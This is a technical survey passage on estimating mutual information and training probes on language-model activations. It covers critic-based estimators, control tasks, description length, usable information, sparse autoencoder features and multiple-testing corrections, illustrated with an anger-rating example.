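$$I_{\text{MINE}}=\mathbb E_{\text{true}}[T]-\ln \mathbb E_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T}\big],\qquad I_{\text{NWJ}}=\mathbb E_{\text{true}}[T]-\mathbb E_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T-1}\big]$$

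With exact averages, neither estimate can exceed the true mutual information with any critic, and the best critic reaches it. For MINE, the best critic is the logarithm of the ratio between a pair's probability and the probability it would have if the two variables were independent. In the two-by-two table, this critic is 0.470 for the two large cells and −0.916 for the two small ones. Its average over true pairs is 0.193 nats (0.278 bits), and MINE's second term is zero, so the estimate equals the true mutual information.

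InfoNCE turns the problem into a multiple-choice quiz. The critic sees one activation vector and $K$ ratings, of which one is the true partner:

$$I_{\text{InfoNCE}}=\mathbb E\left[\ln\frac{e^{T(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j}e^{T(x_i,y_j)}}\right]$$

InfoNCE can estimate at most $\ln K$, even with a perfect score on the quiz. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows that it also underestimates mutual information when the true value is well below that cap. If the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with $K=4$, where the cap is 2 bits, and at most 1.93 bits with $K=64$. The gap closes only as $K$ grows without limit. The researcher also can't plug the trained critic into the definition of mutual information, because the quiz fixes its scores only relative to one another. Ryu and colleagues add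 a "none of these" answer to the quiz. This anchor fixes the scale of the scores and greatly reduces the bias.

A diffusion-based estimator such as MINDE trains a network to remove noise from activation vectors, sometimes with the rating as an extra input and sometimes without it. If the rating carries information about the activations, the network's outputs differ between the two cases. The squared difference, summed over all noise levels, gives an estimate of the mutual information.

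### Limits that no better critic removes

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on procedures that compute a lower bound on mutual information from $N$ samples. If the bound falls below the true value 99% of the time for every possible distribution, then for $N\ge 50$ it is no more than $2\ln N+5$ nats with probability at least 96%.

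Mutual information measures how far the distribution of true pairs, $p$, diverges from the distribution of mismatched pairs, $q$. The proof constructs a third distribution, $\tilde q$, which draws from $p$ with probability $1/N$ and from $q$ otherwise. Every pair is at least $1/N$ times as likely under $\tilde q$ as under $p$, so the divergence of $p$ from $\tilde q$ is at most $\ln N$. Yet at least a quarter of all samples of size $N$ from $\tilde q$ contain nothing drawn from $p$, and those look exactly like samples from $q$. A procedure that reported a divergence of more than $\ln N$ on $q$ would therefore often do so on $\tilde q$ as well, where the report would be false, so it can't meet the guarantee. The bound of $2\ln N+5$ comes from a similar argument about entropy. If no rare value appears twice in a sample of $N$ items, you can't tell from the sample whether the variable has a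 few million rare values or infinitely many.

With 1,000 messages, $\ln N$ is 10 bits and the theorem's limit is 27 bits. Neither limit matters for a ten-point anger rating, whose entropy is at most 3.32 bits, but both matter when comparing a layer with a recording from thousands of voxels, where the mutual information could be hundreds of bits. The theorem applies only to guarantees that hold for any distribution. A method that makes assumptions about the distribution, or gives no guarantee, may still come close to a large true value, and McAllester and Stratos propose one that subtracts one estimated entropy from another. When the signal is a simple label, a probe's prediction error gives a related bound.

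Variance is a separate problem. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least $(e^{I}-1)/n$, where $I$ is the true value in nats and $n$ is the number of mismatched pairs. The same bound holds for MINE when $n$ is large. The variance is high because the averages of $e^T$ depend mostly on a few very rare pairs, which most samples don't contain. With $n=1{,}000$, the standard deviation is at least about 0.05 bits when the true value is 1 bit, and 1.5 bits when it is 10 bits. At 15 bits it is more than 8 bits, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

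Song and Ermon also used images to check whether estimators satisfy the basic properties of mutual information. An estimate should be zero for independent variables, processing the data should not raise it, and it should double for two independent copies of the same problem. No estimator passed every check. Those that model the distributions failed mostly when the true value was low, and those that use a critic failed when it was high.

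### Which estimator works where

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman argued in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) that the number of recorded dimensions matters less for estimating mutual information than the number of dimensions the two sides share. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits through 10 hidden variables, and recovered close to 4 bits from 256 pairs. When the same 4 bits were spread across 500 hidden variables, about 100,000 pairs weren't enough, because each variable carried about 0.008 bits, too little to detect.

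The protocol also includes a check for bad estimates. The researcher splits the data into two parts, then three, up to ten, and estimates the mutual information in each part. If the estimates change linearly with the number of parts, extending the line gives the value for unlimited data. If they curve, the researcher reports a failure instead of a number. In a test on pairs of distorted handwritten digits that shared only their class, which carries about 3.3 bits, the protocol gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs. Training stops when the held-out score peaks, but the protocol reports the score on the training data, so the result estimates the size of the dependence and can't also test whether any exists.

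Foresti and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far and found that no estimator was best overall. Nearest-neighbour methods were the most accurate in low dimensions and needed the least computation. Critic-based estimators stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when the true mutual information was low, but their estimates couldn't reach high values. Diffusion-based estimators could reach the highest values. On 64-dimensional Gaussian data with a true value of 128 nats, one of them estimated about 100, but only 50 after a one-to-one rescaling of each coordinate, which doesn't change the true value. Diffusion-based estimators also tended to overestimate when there were few samples.

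Their test on natural images comes closest to the case of a network layer. They fed pictures through a trained image network, paired them so that the two members shared only their class, and estimated the mutual information between the resulting vectors. The true values ran from 0 to 2.3 nats. The errors, in nats, were:

| Estimator | 16-dimensional vectors | 512-dimensional vectors |
|---|---|---|
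| Nearest neighbours (Kraskov and colleagues) | at most 0.01 | did not finish in time |
| MINE | at most 0.02 | at most 0.05 |
| NWJ | at most 0.03 | at most 0.05 |
| InfoNCE | at most 0.03 | at most 0.03 |
| Diffusion (better of two versions) | 0.07 to 0.23 | numerically unstable |

The critics failed completely on the raw pixels of the same pictures. Someone with 4,096 units and 1,000 messages should therefore compress the activation vector before estimating mutual information, and fit the compression on training messages only. By the data-processing inequality, compression cannot raise the true mutual information, so this errs on the cautious side, but the loss can be large. Abdelaleem and colleagues point out that compressing each side separately sometimes discards exactly the information the two sides share.

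### When a test is enough

Often the researcher only wants to know whether a layer is worth searching further, and doesn't need an estimate in bits. A test is also much harder to get wrong than an estimate. A badly trained critic gives a wrong estimate of mutual information. In a permutation test, a badly trained critic or an ill-suited kernel makes a real dependence less likely to be detected, but it doesn't raise the rate of false alarms, because the shuffled scores come from the same critic or kernel.

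Xu and colleagues show that a permutation test using MINE, NWJ or InfoNCE depends only on the critic's average score on the true pairs. In all three estimators, the term for mismatched pairs averages over all combinations of items, so shuffling leaves it unchanged. The differences between the three formulas therefore affect only the critic's training.

However, a p-value is a poor measure of how strong a relation is. With 10,000 messages, a relation worth 0.01 bits (a correlation of about 0.12 between two evenly split labels) will easily be significant in any ordinary test. A non-significant result doesn't show independence either, because the test can miss dependence carried in a detail as fine as the fifteenth decimal place. Mutual information is worth estimating in bits when the size of the relation matters, for instance when comparing a feature with the ceiling set by the ratings. Only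 ranking several candidates doesn't require an accurate estimator, as long as its errors don't change the order.

### First Contact: scoring an interface without knowing the goal

Reddy, Levine and Dragan relied on such a ranking in *First Contact* (2022). They wanted to judge interfaces that translate a person's signals into actions, such as a program that turns eye movements into key presses, without knowing what the person was trying to do. They scored each interface by the mutual information between the user's command $x_t$ and the change it brought about, from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$:

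$$I\big(x_t;(s_t,s_{t+1})\big)=I(s_t;x_t)+I(x_t;s_{t+1}\mid s_t)$$

The last term measures control, or how much the command determines what happens next. Control alone can't identify a good interface. Scrambling the letters on a keyboard leaves control as high as before, because each key still types exactly one character. The term $I(s_t;x_t)$ measures how consistently the user responds to a given situation. Using it to judge an interface assumes that a confusing interface makes people's commands noisier.

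Reddy and colleagues first applied the score to 540,000 examples recorded in earlier studies, in which people typed by eye gaze, steered a simulated robot arm or landed a spacecraft in a video game. To estimate the score, they trained a critic for only 1,000 steps, far short of convergence, because they only needed to compare interfaces. Across domains, the score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with how well users did.

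In one of the spacecraft datasets, the relation was strongly negative at first. A software assistant was preventing crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence on the next moment but increased it over the whole flight. Measuring the effect on the final state instead made the relation positive. Reddy and colleagues found this fix by looking at the true rewards, which the method is supposed to do without, so the 0.43 somewhat overstates how well the method works without them. They say the choice of time span is the main limit on the method's generality.

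They then used the score to design an interface. Twelve people moved a cursor to a target while the program rotated their mouse movements by an unknown angle. After every ten attempts, an optimiser picked a new angle to try to raise the score. In under 30 minutes, people were reaching the target much faster than with random angles, and the score's rank correlation with performance was 0.87. The optimiser tended to settle near 0 or 180 degrees. At 180 degrees the cursor moves in the opposite direction to the mouse, which people find easy to reverse. One participant described imagining the opposite of the usual movement, and found 90 degrees the hardest.

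The score therefore couldn't distinguish the natural mapping from its mirror image. Users compensated by adapting, but a network's activations don't adapt to a researcher's guess about what they mean. There are about $4\times10^{26}$ ways to rearrange 26 letter keys, and all of them have the same control term. Likewise, the mutual information between a unit and anger is 0.278 bits whether high activation goes with angry messages or calm ones. The table of counts shows which, since 400 of the 500 messages with high activation are angry, but mutual information reduces the table to one number and discards the labels. Because it ignores the labels, it is safe to use when the code is unknown. To find the code, the researcher has to return to the paired items and fit a rule that predicts the rating from the activations.

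## Training a probe to predict the signal

Fitting a probe to paired items is quick and routine, but researchers have disagreed since 2019 over what a high score implies about the network.

### Fitting and scoring

Split the anger ratings at the median again, so that half of the 1,000 messages count as angry. The researcher might use 600 messages for training, 200 for validation and 200 for the final test, keeping each customer's messages in one split. The network stays frozen, and only the probe learns. Most probes take one of three forms:

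- Difference of means. Subtract the average activation vector $h$ of the calm messages from that of the angry ones, and use the result as a direction $w$. A message's score is the weighted sum $w\cdot h$. There is nothing to tune, but a unit that varies widely for unrelated reasons can swamp the score.
- Logistic regression. The probability that a message is angry is $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to raise the probability of the correct labels.
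- A small network. One hidden layer computes $W_1h$, sets negative values to zero and passes the result through a second set of weights. Unlike the other two, it can pick up a U-shaped relation.

Because the units far outnumber the 600 training messages, logistic regression can nearly always separate the two classes perfectly. When it does, the weights keep growing throughout training unless large weights are penalised. The researcher therefore adds the penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the loss and chooses the $\lambda$, layer and token with the best validation score.

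Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, followed this routine on 113 yes/no datasets. They ran each prompt through Google's Gemma-2-9B, took the last token's vector at layer 20 (where plain probes did best) and tried ten settings for each kind of probe. They kept the setting with the highest validation AUROC and scored it on at least 100 test items.

Accuracy is a poor measure of a probe when one answer is much more common than the others. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) probed for grammatical attributes in 36 languages. Their accuracy on Latin was slightly over 65%, but always guessing the most common value would have scored 65%, and they estimated the mutual information to be close to zero.

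### From held-out loss to bits

The loss in logistic regression is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. For a signal $T$ and a representation $R$, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split the loss into two parts:

$$\text{loss}=H(T\mid R)+\mathrm{KL}$$

$H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains when the activations are known. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss is at least $H(T\mid R)$, and therefore

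$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)\;\ge\;H(T)-\text{loss}$$

A balanced yes/no signal has an entropy of 1 bit. If the probe's held-out loss is 0.75 bits, the activations carry at least $1-0.75=0.25$ bits about the signal. Most software reports the loss in nats, and 0.75 bits is about 0.52 nats. The bound doesn't show how much more information the activations might carry, since a better probe could lower the loss.

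The loss has to be measured on held-out messages, because a probe that memorised its training labels would seem to show a full bit of information. The measured loss is an average, so it also has sampling error. If the loss per message has a standard deviation of 0.6 bits, the average over 200 test messages has a standard error of about 0.04 bits.

Overconfidence weakens the bound too. Suppose a probe is right on 80% of messages. If it gives its answer a probability of 0.8 every time, its loss is 0.722 bits and the bound is 0.278 bits, the value computed earlier for the table of 400s and 100s. If it gives its answer a probability of 0.99 every time, the 20% of mistakes have a loss of 6.6 bits each, the average loss rises to 1.34 bits, and the bound is negative and useless. Rescaling the probabilities on validation data usually fixes the overconfidence without changing any answers.

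### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with enough capacity can learn a task from any representation that preserves the input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's score comes from the probe learning the task itself. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model, using part-of-speech tagging, which sorts words into 45 classes such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

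| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, width 1,000 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, width 10 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the wide network memorises random tags nearly as well as it learns real ones. Narrowing the hidden layer raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Weight decay (the penalty on large weights) also raised it at the right setting, as did training the tagging probe on fewer sentences. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, did not help consistently.

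Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity, which is easier to decode from that layer.

The random labels in a control task must depend on something that recurs in the test set. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs. If a separate coin flip set the label of each message, no probe could beat chance on new messages, and the control would not show whether the probe can memorise labels. For the anger data, the researcher could flip one coin per product and give all messages about that product the same label.

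*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a case where a probe could use position as a shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can learn only each position's success rate. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes reported for the main layers beat it.

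Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task, since the labels are random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The representation contains the word identities needed to look up the random labels, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe.

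### The objection that every layer holds the same information

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the distinction between "the representation encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task". They argued that if probing means estimating mutual information, the best probe is the one with the lowest held-out loss, whatever its size, because it gives the tightest bound. They also pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, or the most common tag for a new word. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

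Their second argument undermines probing as a whole. If no two texts produce the same vectors, a layer holds exactly as much information about a signal as the text does. A perfect probe of BERT, the language model they studied, would therefore measure only how well sentences determine tags, which is a fact about language. It would also give the same number for every layer from which the sentence can be recovered.

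Instead of using control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a simpler representation of the same words. Their main baseline was fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They trained 50 probes per estimate and kept the best. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the loss was 0.23 bits from BERT and 0.39 bits from fastText, so context added an estimated 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only 5 of 11 languages. In the other six, the estimated gain was zero or negative, down to −0.13 bits in Turkish. The true gain cannot be negative, and the estimates were too low because it was harder to train probes on BERT's vectors with limited data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing research should measure how easily a probe can extract information, and that nobody had yet defined this rigorously, except possibly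 in the work on usable information described below.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction. A loss of 0.75 bits on a balanced signal can come from a layer with 0.25 bits of information about the signal and a perfect probe, or from a layer with 0.9 bits and a poor probe. The lower bound holds in both cases, but comparing two layers by loss alone confuses differences between the layers with differences between the probes.

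Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that selectivity and Pimentel's gain have nearly the same error and should pick the same probes, but their experiments give this little support. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because the accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion correlated about as weakly. With correlations this low, the choice of criterion can easily change which probe is chosen.

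### Measuring how easily a probe extracts the signal

#### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) treats probing as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe too, so the bits used to send it also count.

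In the online version, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe, at $\log_2K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on everything sent so far, and Alice uses it to encode the next block:

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of labels sent after block $i$, $S$ is the number of blocks, $y$ are the labels, $x$ are the activations, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ items.

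Suppose the 1,000 messages are split into blocks of 125, 125, 250 and 500. The first block takes 125 bits to encode. If the probe's loss on the later blocks is 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 bits per message, the total is $125+119+213+375\approx 831$ bits, against 1,000 without a probe. If a probe on another layer learns nothing until it has trained on 500 messages and then also reaches 0.75, its total is 875 bits. Both probes reach the same final loss, but the first needs less data to predict the signal.

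A variational version sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights that the data leave uncertain. The two versions gave similar results. On ELMo's first layer, a probe was 97.5% accurate on real part-of-speech tags and 91.9% on Hewitt and Liang's control, while the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control. On the word-embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the control (96.3% against 93.7%), but its code was longer, at 267 kilobits against 163. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy on that layer gave the wrong order in 8 of 10 probe settings, while ranking them by description length never did. Researchers who use description length therefore have less need to tune the probe.

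#### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, change the definition of information. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the observer may use, such as all linear probes, and define the usable information from $R$ to $T$ as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid R)$$

where each term is the lowest expected loss that any predictor in $\mathcal V$ can reach, without the activations in the first term and with them in the second. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

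An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it has about zero usable information for a reader without the key. Decryption raises the usable information, which violates the data-processing inequality. A later layer of a model can likewise have more usable information than the input text, which removes the paradox that Pimentel and colleagues found. Usable information also depends on direction. For example, predicting anger from activations may be much easier than predicting activations from anger.

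Under this definition, if the probe was linear, the 0.25 bits from the example are an estimate of the linearly usable information about anger. The estimate tends to be a little low because a probe trained on finite data rarely reaches the best possible loss. Xu and colleagues proved that the estimation error typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with the number of examples $N$ when the family of predictors is simple enough, so the estimate avoids the general limits on measuring mutual information. For linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information is $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the signal.

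The definition also has a conditional form, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses to measure what a representation adds beyond another variable. For the customer messages, that could be how much a layer improves the probe's prediction of anger when the probe is also given the message length.

#### Bayesian mutual information

Usable information assumes the best predictor in the family, which takes unlimited data to find. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure what a learner can extract after seeing a particular dataset $d_N$ of $N$ labelled items:

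$$I_\theta(R\to T\mid d_N)=H_\theta(T\mid d_N)-H_\theta(T\mid R,d_N)$$

Both terms are expected losses on new items, the first for a learner that uses only the label frequencies and the second for one that also reads the activations. The value starts at zero and can be negative. For example, a probe trained on 20 messages might have a loss of 1.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for guessing, so the activations provide −0.3 bits. As $N$ grows, the value approaches the true mutual information if the learner's family contains the true relation, and the usable information otherwise. Description length grows without limit as items are added, so totals can be compared only within the same dataset.

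Pimentel and Cotterell trained ordinary probes with weight decay on datasets of 50 different sizes and plotted the results, so their measure amounts to a carefully defined learning curve. For dependency labels (the grammatical relation between two words) in English, BERT and its relatives made predictions worse when the probe had few examples, while fastText helped from the start. With all the data, ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, provided the most information.

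### Choosing the probe's capacity

How strong a probe should be depends on the claim it is meant to support. A linear probe suits the claim that anger is linearly decodable from a layer. For the claim that the layer contains at least a certain number of bits of information about anger, the best choice is whichever probe has the lowest held-out loss. Problems arise when a researcher uses a strong probe to support a claim about how the layer encodes information.

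Suppose a layer has one direction for friendly or hostile wording and another for whether the delivery went well or badly. To find sarcasm, a researcher labels a message positive if the wording and the outcome clash. If all four combinations are equally common, logistic regression can do no better than a loss of 1 bit, because neither direction alone gives any information about the label. A probe with a small hidden layer classifies every message correctly, but it computes the clash itself from the wording and outcome directions. A larger probe can compute more of the label itself, until its success shows only that the message text determines the label.

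One practical reason to use a linear probe is that the next layer of a network also begins by taking weighted sums of the activations. But if the probe fails, the information may still be there. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where activations are a weighted sum of concept vectors, from linear accessibility, where a weighted sum of activations recovers a concept. A network that stores more concepts than it has units can represent them linearly without making them linearly accessible. Ignoring constant factors, theory suggests that for a million concepts with 100 active at once, about 920 units are enough for a nonlinear method and about 20,000 for a linear one. In a layer of 4,096 units, a nonlinear method might therefore recover concepts that a linear probe misses.

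Reporting results for both a linear probe and the strongest probe shows how much of the signal needs nonlinear decoding. Zhu and Rudzicz's sweep suggests using a small amount of weight decay, a small hidden layer by default, and at least 24,000 gradient steps, after which they saw little gain.

### When the inputs change

A probe's weights depend on which combinations of properties appeared in its training data. Suppose a layer has only two units and stores three concepts as vectors 120 degrees apart, with anger as $(1,0)$, parcels as $(-0.5,0.87)$ and billing as $(-0.5,-0.87)$. The activation vector is the sum of the concepts present. In the training data, the angry messages are about parcels, giving $(0.5,0.87)$, and the calm ones mention both parcels and billing, giving $(-1,0)$. A difference-of-means probe separates them perfectly. But an angry message about billing gives $(0.5,-0.87)$,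 which is exactly on the probe's decision boundary, so the probe can't classify it. Tests that used only parcel complaints would not reveal this failure.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues study this kind of shift, in which familiar concepts appear in new combinations. They show that even when a linear rule on the concepts predicts a label perfectly, predicting it from the activations can require a curved boundary. A linear probe that is perfect on its training distribution can therefore fail on new combinations.

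Probes also learn accidental patterns in the dataset. One dataset used by Kantamneni and colleagues mixed human text with text written by ChatGPT. An autoencoder feature that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the probe read the last token, and the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. When the team ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responded most to punctuation. Running a probe on unrelated text and reading its highest-scoring examples takes little effort and works for any probe.

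### Do sparse autoencoder features make better probes?

If an autoencoder's features correspond to concepts, a probe built on a few of them should need less data than a probe on thousands of raw units, and should work better when the inputs change. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with Google's ready-made autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B. They selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression on them.

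To judge the benefit fairly, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score, and tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options raised the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Autoencoder probes also gave no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce (as few as two examples), classes were imbalanced (as much as 5% to 95%), or labels were wrong (up to half flipped).

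They also did worse than logistic regression when the inputs changed. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations it scored 0.64, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

In the same study, an apparent advantage for autoencoder probes shrank when the baseline improved. Reading only the last token, autoencoder probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised that to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the baseline could also use every token, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight. In one case, a grammar dataset with many wrong labels, a feature that responds to ungrammatical text classified the mislabelled sentences better than logistic regression did, though logistic regression also revealed the wrong labels.

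Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame how autoencoders learn their directions. An autoencoder's encoder computes the coefficients in one pass, whereas classical sparse coding solves a small optimisation problem for each input to find the few directions that best rebuild it. In simulations where the true directions were known, sparse coding with those directions recovered the concepts almost perfectly, even in new combinations. Sparse coding with the autoencoder's learned directions did not perform as well, because many of those directions pointed the wrong way.

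On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding that learned its own directions beat Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the $k$ largest coefficients, on all eight datasets. On Pythia-70M, a very small model, it was the only unsupervised method to beat probes on raw activations. This is the best evidence so far that sparse features can improve on plain probes, but the improvement reported for Gemma-2-2B is over other sparse features. Learning good directions became harder as the number of concepts grew.

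A sparse probe can use a model's units directly, without an autoencoder. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to BERT's activations for each value of a grammatical attribute. Deleting the other units' entries from the fitted means and covariances gives the probe for any subset of units without retraining. They could therefore add units one at a time and keep those that most improved the held-out likelihood. On average, 35 of BERT's 768 units captured most of the information that the probe could find, and two were enough to largely separate English past from present tense.

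Sparse probes, unlike dense ones, identify particular features, but those features may not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders several times on the same activations with different random starting points. In five of the ten models they studied, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal hurt the model most had no counterpart in a second run. They traced this to a few extremely large activations that put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, which each run rebuilt from a different set of features. When they removed that direction before training, between 73% and 99.5% of the top features recurred in the affected models. However, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred, even after the fix. A researcher who reports that one autoencoder feature predicts anger should therefore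 train a second autoencoder and look for the same feature there.

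## Searching thousands of units and features for a match

A probe on a whole layer can predict anger ratings without showing that any single feature tracks them. To find such a feature, a researcher has to score every candidate and keep the best one, but among thousands of unrelated features, a few will match the ratings well by luck.

### Search on some messages, score on others

Suppose the candidates are the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder, and the researcher sets aside 300 of the 1,000 messages for the search, without splitting any customer's messages between the two sets.

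1. On the 300 search messages, compute the correlation between each feature and the anger ratings.
2. Keep the feature with the largest correlation, ignoring its sign, and then note the sign.
3. Compute that one feature's correlation on the 700 held-out messages and report this number.

Mutual information can replace correlation in step 1 to also detect U-shaped relations. If the researcher estimates it by counting, every feature needs the same number of levels. Otherwise, features with more levels would rank too high because of the counting bias.

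Both scores are biased towards features that are often active. Suppose a feature switches on, always at the same strength, for just three of the 300 messages, and readers rated all three two standard deviations angrier than average. Its correlation with the ratings is only 0.20, and its mutual information with them is at most 0.08 bits. To find rare features, the researcher needs more messages of the kind that activate them.

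### How good the best unrelated feature looks

Suppose that none of the 16,384 features has anything to do with anger. About 5% of them, or 819, will still have a p-value below 0.05. With 300 messages, the correlation between an unrelated feature and the ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.058. The largest of 16,384 such correlations is typically a little over four standard deviations from zero, or about 0.24. If this feature were the only one tested, its p-value would be about 0.00003. On the 700 held-out messages, its correlation will usually fall within ±0.07.

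Chance correlations can also hide a real match. If one feature has a true correlation of 0.2 with the ratings, some unrelated feature will correlate more strongly in about three out of four searches on 300 messages. Searching on 700 messages and holding out 300 works better, because the best unrelated feature then reaches only about 0.16 and the real match ranks first almost nine times in ten. The 300 held-out messages are enough to test the top feature, since chance correlations for a single feature mostly stay within ±0.11.

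These figures assume that the features are independent. Overlapping features behave like fewer candidates, so the best score expected by chance is lower. But trying several layers, tokens or autoencoders and keeping the best result enlarges the search, even if the write-up includes only one.

### Corrections for thousands of tests

Testing on held-out messages is enough to establish whether one chosen feature tracks anger, but listing all the features that do requires a stricter threshold for each one.

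The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Here that gives a threshold of 0.05/16,384, or about 0.000003. With 300 messages, a feature needs a correlation of about 0.27 to reach it. The chance of even one false match in the list is at most 5%, no matter how the features overlap. But a feature with a true correlation of 0.2 passes only about one time in eight.

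A permutation test needs at least 327,679 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. Another version needs only about a thousand. It records the largest correlation among all 16,384 features in each shuffle, and accepts a feature only if its real correlation exceeds 95% of those maxima. This also accounts for the overlap between features.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates some false matches in exchange for finding more real ones. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false matches in the list, to a chosen level $q$. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

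$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and reports the first $k$ features. Suppose 164 features have p-values below 0.001. Chance alone would put about 16 of the 16,384 there, which is 10% of the list. With $q=0.1$, the procedure therefore accepts all 164, and possibly more if a longer list also meets the condition.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. For arbitrary dependence, the researcher has to divide $q$ by a factor that grows slowly with the number of tests and is about 10.3 here. The correlations themselves are still inflated after any of these corrections, so the researcher still has to re-score the listed features on held-out messages.

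### Knockoffs for autoencoder features

One autoencoder feature might respond to insults, another to swearing and a third to rows of exclamation marks. All three correlate with anger, so the corrections above would accept them all. The knockoff method is stricter because it aims to select features that carry information about the signal beyond what the other features provide. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied it to autoencoders.

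The method generates a synthetic copy of each feature, called its knockoff. A knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as the original does, but the program that generates it never uses the ratings. The researcher then trains one model on the originals and knockoffs together, and compares the weight $\beta_j$ of each feature with the weight $\tilde\beta_j$ of its knockoff:

$$W_j=|\beta_j|-|\tilde\beta_j|$$

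If a feature adds nothing, the model has no reason to prefer it to its knockoff, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features at or below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless features are at or above $t$. The method accepts every feature with $W_j\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

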